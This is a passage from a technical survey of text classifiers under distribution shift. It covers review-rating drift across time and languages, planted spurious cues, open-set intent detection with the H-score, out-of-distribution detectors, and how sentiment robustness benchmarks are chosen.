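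Classifiers of star ratings may go out of date more slowly than classifiers of news topics because the words that signal a rating change slowly. A classifier can recognise "stopped working after a week" as a complaint about a phone it has never seen, whereas in news a new name often determines the topic. In tests by Alkhalifa and colleagues, classifiers trained on old book reviews did as well on newer ones, which fits this explanation. Review labels are also more stable, since Amazon and Yelp kept the same five stars throughout while HuffPost opened, closed and renamed sections.

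However, part of the difference may come from the training data. The Amazon classifier was trained on a million reviews from 14 years, and the HuffPost classifier in Wild-Time on 35,558 headlines from four years. Rerunning the Amazon test with about 35,000 reviews from four years would show how much of the classifier's steadiness comes from the reviews rather than from the size and time span of the training set.

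### Other languages

The corpus by Keung and colleagues allows an unusually clean comparison between languages because it has 200,000 training reviews in each of six languages. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT, which Google trained on text in many languages, on reviews in one language and tested it on the others.

The classifier trained on English reviews scored 63.3% on English and averaged 44.0% on the other five languages. Classifiers trained on those languages averaged 58.4% on their own test reviews. By the formula in the previous section, 4.9 points of the 19.3-point drop come from harder reviews and 14.4 from the shift. Keung and colleagues used labelled reviews in the target language to decide which version of each model to keep, and the shift's share would probably be a little larger if they had not. The mix of products also changes with the language, since the Chinese reviews are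 heavily skewed towards books.

The table collects the review experiments that compare source and target training on the same test reviews:

| Source and target | Trained on source | Trained on target | Points lost to the shift | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon to 2013, then 2016 | 76.3% | 77.1% | 0.8 | Koh and colleagues |
| Yelp to 2013, then 2018 | 76.7% | 79.6% | 2.9 | Koh and colleagues |
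| Four Amazon categories, then pet supplies | 76.8% | 78.8% | 2.0 | Koh and colleagues |
| Four Amazon categories, then clothing | 75.2% | 83.0% | 7.8 | Koh and colleagues |
| English reviews, then German | 48.1% | 62.0% | 13.9 | Keung and colleagues |
| English reviews, then Japanese | 39.0% | 57.2% | 18.2 | Keung and colleagues |

### The limit that star ratings set

No classifier can predict stars perfectly from text, because people who write similar reviews give different ratings. Koh and colleagues print a review whose writer calls a pair of shoes "decent", complains that the colour fades very quickly, and gives five stars. Another buyer might have written the same words and given three.

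The English results by Keung and colleagues suggest that most errors are of this borderline kind. They recommend scoring models by mean absolute error, which counts how far each prediction misses:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |y_i − ŷ_i|

Here y_i is the true rating of review i, ŷ_i is the predicted rating, and n is the number of reviews. The English classifier was wrong on 36.7% of reviews, and its MAE was 0.43 stars. Its wrong predictions were therefore off by 0.43 / 0.367 = 1.17 stars on average, so at least 83% of them were off by exactly one star. When Keung and colleagues dropped the three-star reviews and classified the rest only as positive or negative, the English error rate fell to 6.3%.

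More data of the same kind would hardly help, since doubling the English training set from 100,000 to 200,000 reviews raised accuracy only from 63.2% to 63.3%. Adding the review's title and product category to the text raised accuracy from 56.5% to 63.3%, so some of the information missing from the text was elsewhere in the record. Asking people to guess the stars from the same input would show how much of the remaining error comes from the ratings.

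Accuracy doesn't show how serious a classifier's errors are under shift. If a classifier starts to call some four-star reviews five-star, accuracy falls as much as if it had mistaken the same number of rave reviews for complaints. The first change matters much less, and MAE reflects the difference. Accuracy figures from different review corpora are also hard to compare. The 63.3% comes from a test set with equal numbers of each rating, where guessing gets 20%, while the 76.0% on Amazon reviews comes from a more natural mix, probably with many five-star reviews, which are easy to classify.

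### Planted cues

The experiments described so far used shifts that came from real differences between reviews. Two studies from 2026 instead insert a cue into the text and control how often it matches the label.

A classifier may learn that Amazon reviews are usually positive, then fail if they become mostly negative. To study this problem, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, added strings such as "amazon.xxx" and "yelp.yyy" to reviews so that the string pointed to the correct sentiment in 90% of the training examples. They then tested BERT on reviews where the string was right 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% or 10% of the time. With standard training, the F1 score fell from 91.39 to 37.78 as that share fell from 90% to 10%.

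The test sets have equal numbers of each class, so F1 is close to accuracy here, and the two end points give a rough estimate of BERT's accuracy on each group of reviews. It was right on about 98% of reviews where the string agreed with the sentiment and on about 31% where it disagreed. The second figure is worse than random guessing, so BERT had largely learned to classify by the string instead of the rest of the review.

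Yu and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps an untouched copy of BERT beside the one in training. The method learns a component C that is similar in both copies, on the theory that fine-tuning on the planted data changes the parts that depend on the string. It also computes a summary Φ of the surface wording. To make a prediction, it combines the review's own C with the Φ of other reviews in the same batch, chosen at random, and averages the results:

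p(y) ≈ (1/K) × Σ_k p(y | C, Φ_k)

K is 20 in the experiments. Since Φ comes from other reviews, a string in this review has less influence on the answer. The score at 10% rose from 37.78 to 49.22. By the same rough estimate, the method was right on about 44% of the reviews with a misleading string, which is a clear improvement but still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The ranking of methods depends on how the cue is planted. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues tied the sentiment to common words such as "and" and "the". Averaging the network's weights over several points in training then beat their method at 10% agreement on Amazon reviews, by 59.75 to 56.40. Their method did better when they made the planted signal four times as strong, but the two performed about the same at eight times. They also found that the advantage over standard training disappeared with enough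 training data.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted actors' names in IMDB film reviews, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. They compared standard training with IRM, short for invariant risk minimisation, which needs at least two groups of training data, called environments. In one, the name always agreed with the sentiment, and in the other it agreed 85% of the time. IRM minimises

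Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R_e(w · Φ)‖²], evaluated at w = 1

Here R_e is the average error in environment e, Φ is the classifier's raw output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient measures how much an environment's error would change if every prediction became slightly more or less confident. A classifier that relies on the name would need to be very confident in the environment where the name is always right and less confident in the other. No single confidence level suits both, so the penalty is high. A classifier that relies on the review's own words avoids this conflict.

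| Test reviews | Standard training | IRM with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, no name added | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Added name agrees with the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Added name disagrees | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM gained 9.7 points on reviews with a misleading name and lost 4.3 on untouched ones. In a mixture of only these two kinds, it would give a net gain if more than about 31% of the reviews had a misleading name. A weaker penalty, with λ = 10, gave much the same overall accuracy as standard training and only slightly reduced the dependence on names.

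Grunenwald and colleagues built the two environments to differ in the cue they wanted the classifier to ignore. No such cue is known for the natural shift between Amazon reviewers, and IRM scored below standard training there. Grunenwald and colleagues also used a simpler classifier, training only the output layer of DistilBERT.

They also ran an experiment on Amazon book reviews, but the label was whether readers found the review helpful, not the review's sentiment. When they flipped more of the training labels at random, models trained the standard way relied more on the planted cue, while those trained with IRM changed little. If the same holds for star ratings, noise in them could make a star classifier more likely to pick up incidental cues such as the name of a website.

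When researchers plant a cue, they know what caused the drop and can vary the cue's strength. These experiments show how badly a classifier can fail if the data contain such a cue, but not how often real reviews contain one. Natural splits show what has happened on Amazon or Yelp, but usually make it hard to separate the cause from other changes. The 54-point fall in the experiment by Yu and colleagues is therefore compatible with the one-point fall over five years of Amazon reviews.

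### Which of the data still exist?

Amazon's registry marks the Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus, by Keung and colleagues, as deprecated. After FynoM asked in the Hugging Face discussion thread *DatasetGenerationError* why the download failed, Hugging Face staff contacted the corpus's creators, who replied that Amazon had decided to stop distributing it. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus* now lists it as defunct. Hugging Face's *Defunct dataset* also lists Amazon US Reviews, a separate collection, as defunct.

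A partial copy remains on Hugging Face as part of the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a suite for testing embeddings. It has all 200,000 training and 5,000 test reviews per language, but only the text and star rating fields. The average text length suggests that the text field joins each review to its title. The legal status of such copies is uncertain because Amazon's license did not let users transfer or sublicense the corpus.

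This copy can still be used to predict stars and repeat the tests between languages. It no longer includes the product categories, which were the labels in the task by Kim and colleagues, so that task can't be rebuilt from it. The reviewer IDs are also missing, so the data can't be split by reviewer. Kim and colleagues published their own dataset with their paper, and if those files include the review texts, the original task is still available there.

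Researchers could build a replacement from McAuley Lab's Amazon Reviews 2023 collection, which has star ratings and product details, but the task would be different. Keung and colleagues took at most 20 reviews per product and 20 per reviewer, and dropped any review containing a word that fewer than 20 other reviews used. The second rule removes many new brand names and misspellings, so a corpus rebuilt without it would probably be harder to classify. Scores on it could not be compared with the published ones, so researchers would have to rerun the older methods.

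Keung and colleagues point out that Yelp updates its public files from time to time and does not offer earlier versions for download. A researcher who downloads the files today cannot be sure of getting the reviews that Koh and colleagues used, even with the same years and sampling rule. Publishing the identifiers of the chosen reviews would let others check how many are still available.

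## What happens when the set of labels changes?

Suppose an assistant recognises 150 intents, such as setting an alarm or paying a bill, and a user asks for something that none of them covers. A standard classifier returns one of its 150 labels anyway, so the assistant needs a way to answer "none of these".

How hard it is to handle new classes depends on what the developer knows about them in advance. *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift*, a survey by Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues (2026), divides the research into three problems. In learning with the Universum, the developer has sample texts that belong to none of the known classes and can train on them. In zero-shot learning, the developer has no examples of the new classes but knows what they are, for instance from their names. In open-set learning, the developer knows nothing about the new classes, so the classifier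 can only flag their texts as unknown. Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues expect continual learning, which updates a classifier as new classes arrive, to solve many of the problems that changing classes cause, although someone still has to notice a new class before the classifier can learn it.

### Two collections of requests

Larson and colleagues built CLINC-150 for this purpose from crowd workers' requests, with 15 intents in each of ten parent categories. According to Clinc's *oos eval*, the dataset's page on GitHub, each intent has 100 training, 20 validation and 30 test requests. There are also 100 out-of-scope requests for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Out-of-scope requests make up 18% of the test set, which may not match the share a real assistant receives.

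Studies that use CLINC-150 do not always test on the same requests. *Agentic Clustering* uses a version called "plus", with 5,500 test requests, and notes that an earlier clustering study used a different version called "small". *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) tests four parent categories separately, as if each were its own assistant with 15 intents, but keeps the same out-of-scope requests. None of those requests fit the other 135 intents, so the test does not check whether a banking assistant rejects a request to book a flight, as a real one would have to.

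FitzGerald and colleagues built MASSIVE, which has 60 intents grouped into 18 categories, from an English dataset called SLURP. To study unknown requests, researchers withhold some of its categories from training and treat requests in those categories as unknown. Because the same requests exist in all 51 languages, a researcher could withhold the same intents in each language and compare how well a detector works.

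### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors give each text x a score s(x) and compare it with a threshold w:

- If s(x) > w, the classifier returns its most probable label.
- Otherwise, it returns "unknown".

The most common score is the probability of the top label, or top softmax probability:

s(x) = max_k p(y = k | x)

Another score is the negative Mahalanobis distance from the text to the nearest class of training texts, so distant texts score low.

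A developer who has no examples of unknown classes must set the threshold w using examples of known classes. Kim and colleagues sort the scores and take the value at the 95% point, which by convention normally means that 95% of familiar inputs score above w. With 1,000 held-out source requests, for example, w would be the score that 950 of them exceed.

This rule controls false alarms only for texts that resemble the source. If the known classes have also shifted, their texts tend to get lower scores, and more of them fall below w. Kim and colleagues tested BERT on HuffPost headlines from 2014 using two different scores. With the top probability as the score, BERT labelled 26.7% of known-class headlines correctly and flagged 79.0% of unknown-class ones. With cosine similarity to the nearest training text, it labelled 40.6% correctly and flagged 37.4%. The classifier is presumably the same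 in both cases, so the top-probability threshold rejected correct labels for at least 13.9% of the known-class headlines.

### The H-score and a failure

The H-score combines these two kinds of accuracy. If a_C is the accuracy on common classes and a_U is the share of unknown inputs that the system flags, then:

H = 2 × a_C × a_U / (a_C + a_U)

A known input that the system flags as unknown counts as an error in a_C. A system cannot score well by flagging every input or no inputs.

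One method in the comparison, AdSPT, flagged 98.69% of the unknown inputs on CLINC-150 but labelled only 3.96% of the known ones correctly. Its H-score from these averages is:

H = 2 × 3.96 × 98.69 / (3.96 + 98.69) = 7.6

The published H-score is 7.55 because it averages the scores of four separate runs. An ordinary mean of the two accuracies would be 51.3, which would make an almost useless assistant look mediocre. UAN, a computer vision method with a fixed threshold chosen for images, failed in the opposite way. It flagged no unknown inputs on any of the eight shifts, so its H-score was always zero.

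Kim and colleagues suspect that an unstable threshold caused AdSPT's failure, but the adapted classifier itself was probably poor too. With cosine similarity as the score, AdSPT flagged only 6.96% of unknown inputs, yet it labelled just 42.94% of the known ones correctly, against 74.53% for BERT with ordinary fine-tuning. On three random class splits of the same corpus, AdSPT's H-scores were between 31.8 and 48.6, so the failure was specific to the alphabetical split.

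The H-score gives known and unknown inputs equal weight, however common each is in practice. On CLINC-150, the UniOT method labelled 64.14% of known inputs correctly and flagged 77.36% of unknown ones, for an H-score of 69.88. OVANet labelled 83.49% of known inputs correctly but flagged only 31.24% of unknown ones, for an H-score of 45.45. If 5% of an assistant's requests were unknown, OVANet would handle 80.9% of all requests correctly and UniOT only 64.8%. UniOT would handle more requests correctly only if more than about 30% were unknown. This calculation counts all errors equally, but Larson and colleagues consider it worse to miss an out-of-scope request than to reject a valid one.

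### Methods that expect unknown classes

Kim and colleagues compared two families of methods that also learn from unlabelled target texts. UDALM and AdSPT assume that source and target have the same classes. UDALM continues BERT's original training on target texts by having it predict missing words. AdSPT adds trainable prompt vectors and trains the network so that another model cannot distinguish source texts from target texts. Both need a threshold afterwards to flag inputs from unknown classes.

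OVANet and UniOT, which come from computer vision, are designed for data that may contain unknown classes. OVANet trains a yes-or-no classifier for each class, so it can reject even the most likely label. UniOT matches target texts to source classes using optimal transport, a way of matching two sets of points with the smallest total distance between them.

The table gives H-scores, using the top probability as the score for methods that need one. The BERT column shows ordinary fine-tuning without adaptation, which Kim and colleagues report only in their appendix.

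| Target | BERT | UDALM | AdSPT | OVANet | UniOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC-150 | 67.82 | 71.28 | 7.55 | 45.45 | 69.88 |
| HuffPost 2013 | 59.64 | 55.15 | 65.38 | 35.64 | 59.14 |
| HuffPost 2014 | 39.75 | 36.14 | 42.93 | 38.56 | 45.23 |
| HuffPost 2015 | 40.30 | 35.56 | 40.78 | 39.21 | 39.82 |
| HuffPost 2016 | 43.53 | 39.28 | 42.55 | 38.03 | 44.60 |
| HuffPost 2017 | 43.64 | 37.08 | 41.36 | 40.46 | 44.36 |
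| MASSIVE | 41.79 | 39.28 | 45.32 | 47.12 | 56.52 |
| Amazon | 19.70 | 22.85 | 27.12 | 43.38 | 49.90 |

On the two easy shifts, CLINC-150 and HuffPost 2013, a method that assumes fixed labels scored best. On the later HuffPost years, no method clearly won. In 2015, 2016 and 2017, plain BERT with a threshold scored within about one point of the best method, which is less than the typical variation between runs, so adaptation added almost nothing.

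The methods built for unknown classes clearly did better on Amazon. UniOT flagged 70.98% of the reviews from unknown product types, while UDALM flagged only 15.10%. But UniOT was less accurate on the known types, at 38.60% against UDALM's 47.69%.

Kim and colleagues also varied the threshold and found that, with the right value, the fixed-label methods could beat the others on CLINC-150 and on HuffPost from 2013 to 2016. But finding that value requires labelled target data, which a developer would lack, so these results are an upper bound. Thresholds set without such data were unstable. Across four runs on Amazon, AdSPT flagged a mean of 30.93% of the unknown reviews, with a standard deviation of 26.14 points.

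When the top probability is the confidence score, the methods built for unknown classes are reported to do best at every threshold on HuffPost 2017, MASSIVE and Amazon. But with cosine similarity, UDALM reached 64.67 on MASSIVE, above the 56.52 of UniOT, a method built for unknown classes. Switching to cosine similarity did not help UDALM on Amazon, where it scored 20.96, and it lowered UDALM's result on HuffPost 2013 from 55.15 to 34.12. A developer without target labels cannot know which confidence score will work.

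Whether fixed-label methods do well on easy shifts also depends on the class split. UniOT beat both UDALM and AdSPT on all three random splits of CLINC-150, and it ranked first or second among the eight methods on every random split of CLINC-150 and MASSIVE. The evidence for UniOT is therefore somewhat stronger than it appears from the table, at least for intents.

### Near, mid and far unknowns

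Unknown inputs vary in how much they resemble the known classes. Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAutoNLU*, which describes a software library that builds text classifiers automatically, distinguish four levels:

| Level | Unknown inputs | Example for a classifier of MASSIVE requests |
|---|---|---|
| Close | Withheld classes from a parent category the classifier knows | Cancelling an alarm, when it knows only setting one |
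| Mid | Withheld classes from other parent categories | Playing music, when it knows no music intents |
| Far | Texts from another dataset | Customer questions from Banking77, a dataset about banking |
| Very far | Gibberish | Random letters arranged like words in a sentence |

Their test uses three of these levels. It chooses 80% of the classes at random as known and treats the other 20% as mid. It then adds texts from another intent dataset and gibberish, with equal numbers from each level. The "mid" label is imprecise because the random choice ignores parent categories. MASSIVE has about three intents per parent, so many withheld intents would share a parent with a known one and would actually be close.

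The library scored well on known intents, with a macro-F1 between 0.876 and 0.921 on four datasets, but its F1 on unknown inputs was only 0.378 to 0.761. Part of this gap comes from the test's design. There are only about as many unknown inputs as there are examples in one large class, so wrongly flagging even a few known inputs lowers the F1 considerably. Suppose a detector wrongly rejects 5% of 1,000 known requests and catches 90% of the unknown ones. With 60 unknown requests, it flags 54 of them and 50 known ones, so its F1 is 0.66. With 1,000 unknown requests, the same detector has an F1 of 0.92. The H-score would be the same in both cases, because it does not depend on how many inputs of each kind there are.

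The test may also overstate the library's performance because the library sets its threshold using randomly generated gibberish, and a third of the unknown test inputs are gibberish too. Arshinov and colleagues report only one F1 for all three levels together, so a reader cannot tell how much of the score comes from the easy gibberish inputs.

Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) do report the levels separately in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*. They merged similar HuffPost categories, reducing 42 to 17, and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on the seven largest. They then tested eight detectors on various texts that the classifier should flag. The table shows results for the top probability and for the best detector, which measures a text's distance to its nearest neighbours in the training data. The last column gives the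 share of unknown texts that pass when the threshold lets 95% of known headlines through.

| Unknown texts | Average words | AUC, top probability | AUC, nearest neighbours | Share that passes, top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines from the ten other categories | 9.8 | 74.2% | 80.1% | 82.3% |
| Tweets sorted by topic | 29.8 | 74.8% | 92.9% | 77.3% |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 9.5 | 84.2% | 96.4% | 61.3% |
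| Yelp reviews | 133.1 | 95.3% | 99.5% | 21.5% |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 231.2 | 96.6% | 99.8% | 19.6% |
| Texts in other languages | 19.1 | 95.1% | 99.6% | 29.3% |

A detector based on the classifier's top probability mistook more than four in five headlines from unknown categories for known news, but only one in five film reviews. Tested only on film reviews, the detector would seem to work fairly well, even though it would miss most headlines on new topics.

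Far texts also differ from the training data in length and style, not only in subject. The average headline has ten words and the average IMDB review has 231, so a detector can tell them apart without using their subject. Of the three review sets, the film-review sentences, which are as short as headlines, were the hardest to detect, and Baran and colleagues suggest that this is because of their length. In use, a news classifier will receive news on topics it was not trained on much more often than film reviews.

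Nonsense can also be hard to detect. Baran and colleagues made meaningless headlines by drawing words at random from the headlines of each known category. The best detector had an AUC of only 67.6% on these, and using the classifier's top probability as the score gave 59.0%. The words still pointed to a topic, and the classifier apparently relied on them with little regard for their order. The *OpenAutoNLU* test uses random letters, which contain no such words, so success on it is little evidence of how well a detector handles garbled text made of real words.

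Testing on far texts can also make a new method look more useful than it is. In *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) averaged the network's representations of every word at every layer and used the average to compute Mahalanobis distance. On benchmarks that pair datasets from different tasks, such as film reviews with newsgroup posts, the method accepted 3.12% of unknown texts as known, compared with 12.45% for the best earlier method. It hardly helped with new classes from the same corpus, where AUC rose from 83.41% to 83.83% on HuffPost and from 97.58% to 97.88% on CLINC-150. The paper's explanation is that the method mainly picks up general linguistic differences, which help it detect changes of style or source.

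The out-of-scope requests in CLINC-150 were thus much easier to detect than new HuffPost categories, but new intents are not always easy to detect. Kim and colleagues got an AUC of 86.55%, also with a Mahalanobis distance, when they used whole parent categories of CLINC-150 as the unknown classes. They used BERT instead of RoBERTa and far fewer classes, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Their known requests had also shifted, which is another likely reason for the lower figure.

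Another common protocol withholds intents at random. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* treats 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as known and repeats each experiment five times. With 75% known, each parent category in CLINC-150 has on average about 11 known intents and four unknown ones, so an unknown request is often similar to known intents. That similarity makes the test harder, and more realistic for an assistant that gains new features within areas it already covers. The paper also moves all 1,200 out-of-scope requests into the test set, so its unknown inputs again include both near and far ones.

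### HuffPost's five largest categories against the rest

Chen and colleagues took their HuffPost test from Arora and colleagues, who treat the five largest categories as known and the other 36 as unknown. The five largest by Misra's counts are Politics, Wellness, Entertainment, Travel, and Style & Beauty.

Categories are divided into known and unknown by size, so similar topics can end up in different groups. Wellness is known but Healthy Living is unknown, although one may have replaced the other, and Style & Beauty is known but Style is unknown. Politics is known, but World News and Worldpost, which also cover elections and governments, are not. A detector is still marked wrong if it treats a Healthy Living story as known.

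Unknown categories that overlap with known ones lower AUC in proportion to their share of the unknown texts, because AUC is an average over those texts. Healthy Living has 6,694 of the roughly 114,000 headlines outside the top five, or about 6%. If a detector could not distinguish these from known headlines at all, their AUC would be 50%, and the overall AUC of 78.9% for the top probability would correspond to about 80.7% on the other unknown headlines. If overlapping categories made up 20% of the unknown headlines, the AUC on the rest would be about 86.1%. Healthy Living alone therefore has a small effect, and a larger one would require considerable overlap in other categories.

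The task also seems hard without near-duplicates. After Baran and colleagues merged similar categories, using the classifier's top probability to detect the remaining unknown categories gave an AUC of 74.2%, no better than in the original split. The comparison is loose because the classifier learned seven broad categories instead of five, but merging clearly did not make detection easy.

Arora and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of known and unknown headlines, using only which words appear. It should be hard to beat, because a real detector would not have labelled examples of the unknown headlines. Its AUC was 99.6% on a similar test built from Wikipedia categories but only 72.0% on HuffPost, below the 78.9% for the top probability. The words of a headline alone evidently do not separate the two groups well, though a stronger model trained on the same examples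 might score higher.

The number of known categories also affects detection. In a separate experiment, Arora and colleagues began with the 40 largest categories as known and moved ten at a time to the unknown side. Detection by top probability improved as more categories were moved. Using only five known categories therefore makes detection easier, and a classifier for a news site with dozens of sections will probably miss more new topics.

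### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better score or threshold will not fix these problems. Detectors based on probabilities measure how uncertain the classifier is among the known labels, while detectors based on distance measure how unusual its internal representation of the input is. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

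The three properties do not always occur together, because a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. A classifier of cars and trucks need not learn what distinguishes a dog from either, and may label a dog a truck with high confidence. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of images from those classes correctly, but its representations of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. A Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 53.7% on the dogs, close to guessing. High uncertainty can also be misleading, since a headline about a senator's new film could fit either Politics or Entertainment without being out of place in a news corpus.

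Most of their evidence concerns images, but they also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They set thresholds that let 95% of familiar examples through. More than 95% of the examples from SNLI, a second dataset for the same task, also passed, and so did more than 92% of those from QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question.

The SNLI result is weaker evidence than it looks because the labels are the same in both datasets. In tests by Arora and colleagues, a model that scored 84.8% on the familiar dataset still scored 80.4% on SNLI, so accepting the SNLI examples was mostly the right decision. QNLI shows the problem better because its task is different.

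Li and colleagues also considered adding an "anything else" class to catch unknown inputs and training on examples of it. They found that this works only for inputs that resemble those examples. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters and mice.

Adding a class for unknown inputs also worked poorly on intent data. Larson and colleagues trained a 151st class on 100 out-of-scope requests, and it missed most of the out-of-scope requests in the test set. Arshinov and colleagues gave their classifier far more unknown examples, half as many as the known ones, drawn from the same three levels as the test set. Its F1 on unknown inputs fell on three of the four datasets and rose slightly on the other, from 0.761 to 0.782. The extra class can still be useful when a team can collect real requests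 that its assistant failed to handle, since future ones will probably resemble them.

Li and colleagues show that detectors can fail badly, but not how often they fail on text. An AUC of 97.6% on the out-of-scope requests in CLINC-150 is hard to dismiss, even if those requests are relatively easy. A classifier that separates 150 intents has to learn many distinctions, and some of them will help it detect requests outside those intents. A three-class image classifier is an extreme case by comparison. Li and colleagues accept that pre-training on many classes generally improves detection, but they found that the errors remained even in very large image models.

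When a shift keeps the labels the same, a low top probability is a reasonable warning that the classifier's answer may be wrong. This is useful because an assistant's user cares whether the answer is right, not which distribution the request came from. The warning is unreliable for unknown classes, where every label is wrong and the classifier may still be confident.

The criticism applies most directly to classifiers that have seen only source data. OVANet and UniOT also learn from unlabelled target texts, which include the unknown inputs. On Amazon, UniOT raised the H-score to 49.90, from 19.70 for plain BERT, which fits the view that source data alone lack the necessary information. UDALM and AdSPT saw the same target texts and gained much less, so the method must also use them to look for new classes. A team has such texts in its logs only after it has launched its assistant.

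## How does a standard suite compare with ad hoc evaluation?

A standard suite such as WILDS or Wild-Time fixes the datasets, splits and metrics in advance. In ad hoc evaluation, a researcher trains a classifier on one public dataset and tests it on a few others picked for that study. Ad hoc tests are quick to set up and can target any shift the researcher chooses, but often nobody has checked how hard the shift is. Suite builders usually do check, but some keep only the hard shifts, so their suites may not represent shifts in general.

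### How researchers pick their own tests

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists the datasets used in earlier robustness studies. Nine of these studies cover sentiment. Three use the same four corpora (SST, IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews), and the other six each use a different mix. Seven of the nine combine SST with IMDB or with edited IMDB reviews. SST is a corpus of film-review sentences, and SST-2 is a smaller version of it with only two labels.

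A recent example comes from Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* They study distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to copy the predictions of a larger "teacher". For sentiment, they train on SST-2 and test on four other collections: tweets, product reviews, Yelp reviews and financial news. Their method paraphrases each training text five times and checks whether the teacher's prediction changes. If D is the average disagreement between the teacher's predictions on the different versions, the example gets the weight

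w = exp(−D / τ)

where τ controls how sharply the weight falls. The student therefore learns most from examples on which the teacher is steady.

With ordinary distillation, a small DeBERTa student scored 92.73% on SST-2, 91.39% on Yelp and 87.29% on product reviews. The new method raised the Yelp score by 0.03 points and the product-review score by 0.29, less than the variation between runs (about 0.2 and 1.2 points). Kannangara and Dutta attribute the small gains to sentiment already being stable under ordinary distillation. On question answering, where the ordinary student lost far more under shift, the method nearly doubled one score, from 28.23 to 52.06. The sentiment tests were too easy to show whether the method helps with sentiment.

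Their main comparison of methods also leaves out the tweets and the financial news. Scores for these two collections come from a separate experiment on how many paraphrases to use, which includes no competing method. The student scored about 89% on tweets, but the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary distillation would have done as well.

### One pair of datasets, many results

Several studies train on SST and test on Yelp, so their results should be comparable. They are not:

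| Study and model | SST | Yelp | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelenić and colleagues, ELECTRA | 88.60% | 95.05% | +6.45 |
| Jelenić and colleagues, RoBERTa | 87.70% | 94.13% | +6.43 |
| Arora and colleagues | 93.8% | 94.4% | +0.6 |
| Kannangara and Dutta, DeBERTa student | 92.73% | 91.39% | −1.34 |
| Kannangara and Dutta, Qwen student | 93.46% | 84.69% | −8.77 |

Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) report the two largest gains in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*. Both of their classifiers were trained on SST but made fewer than half as many errors on Yelp as on SST. The researchers attribute this to Yelp reviews being longer and containing more clues to the writer's opinion.

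Another likely cause is the version of SST. Their training set has 8,544 sentences, which matches SST's training split with neutral sentences included. SST-2 leaves those sentences out, but their version probably keeps them and labels each one positive or negative. That would explain why their classifiers scored about 88% on SST while the others scored about 93%. Most of the apparent gain on Yelp would then come from an unusually hard source test.

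The size of the drop also depends on the model. The Qwen student lost more than six times as many points as the DeBERTa student from the same study, and its Yelp score varied by about three points between runs. A single figure for "the SST-to-Yelp shift" therefore applies only to one model and one copy of the data.

An easy target dataset can also make detector results misleading. Jelenić and colleagues tried to distinguish the Yelp reviews from SST data. With ELECTRA, using the classifier's top probability as the detection score gave an AUC of 42.96%, worse than guessing, because the classifier was more confident on Yelp than on SST. By the usual standard the detector failed, although the classifier's confidence was justified.

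### The case against popular pairs

Yuan and colleagues argue that researchers tend to choose test sets because they are popular, and that many of the resulting shifts are too small or too easy. To measure how close two datasets are in meaning, they embed each text with SimCSE, average the embeddings within each dataset, and take the cosine similarity of the two averages, on a scale where 100 means identical. SST and IMDB score 84.62, the third highest of the 21 pairs they compared. They therefore consider testing an SST classifier on IMDB close to an ordinary in-distribution test.

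A T5-large model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews scored 90.94% on new Amazon reviews and 92.69% on IMDB, so the shifted test, IMDB, was easier than the ordinary one.

The two scores are not quite comparable, however, because Amazon has three labels in this experiment (negative, neutral and positive) and IMDB has no neutral label. Neutral reviews are probably the hardest to label, so a test set without them is easier. DSC, the other two-label dataset in the comparison, gave the highest score of all, at 95.63%. The general point still holds, because the same classifier scored 89.25% on Yelp, which has three labels, a loss of only 1.7 points.

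### How BOSS chooses its sentiment tests

To replace popular pairs, Yuan and colleagues built BOSS, a suite of 20 datasets. It covers sentiment, toxic language, natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), the recognition of names in text, and question answering. Each task has one source and three targets. For sentiment, they chose these datasets as follows:

1. They searched two dataset websites and a library of language-research papers, and dropped datasets released before the 2010s. Seven candidates remained. Where possible, they converted the labels to negative, neutral and positive. For star ratings, this meant keeping reviews with one, three and five stars and discarding the rest.
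2. They chose a source that was large and varied. They ruled out DSC and IMDB for having no neutral label, and SemEval and SST for having fewer than 10,000 texts per label. They preferred Amazon to Yelp because it covers 29 kinds of product.
3. They calculated the similarity between every pair of datasets.
4. They fine-tuned T5-large on Amazon and tested it on all the candidates.
5. They allowed at most one dataset from each kind of text, and gave priority to datasets that were unlike the source and caused a large drop.

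| Dataset | Kind of text | Average words per test text | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy of the Amazon classifier | Role in BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 55 | 100 | 90.94% | Source |
| DSC | Product reviews | 130 | 86.02 | 95.63% | None |
| DynaSent | Adversarial sentences | 14 | 57.30 | 47.38% | Target |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | 132 | 49.22 | 89.25% | None |
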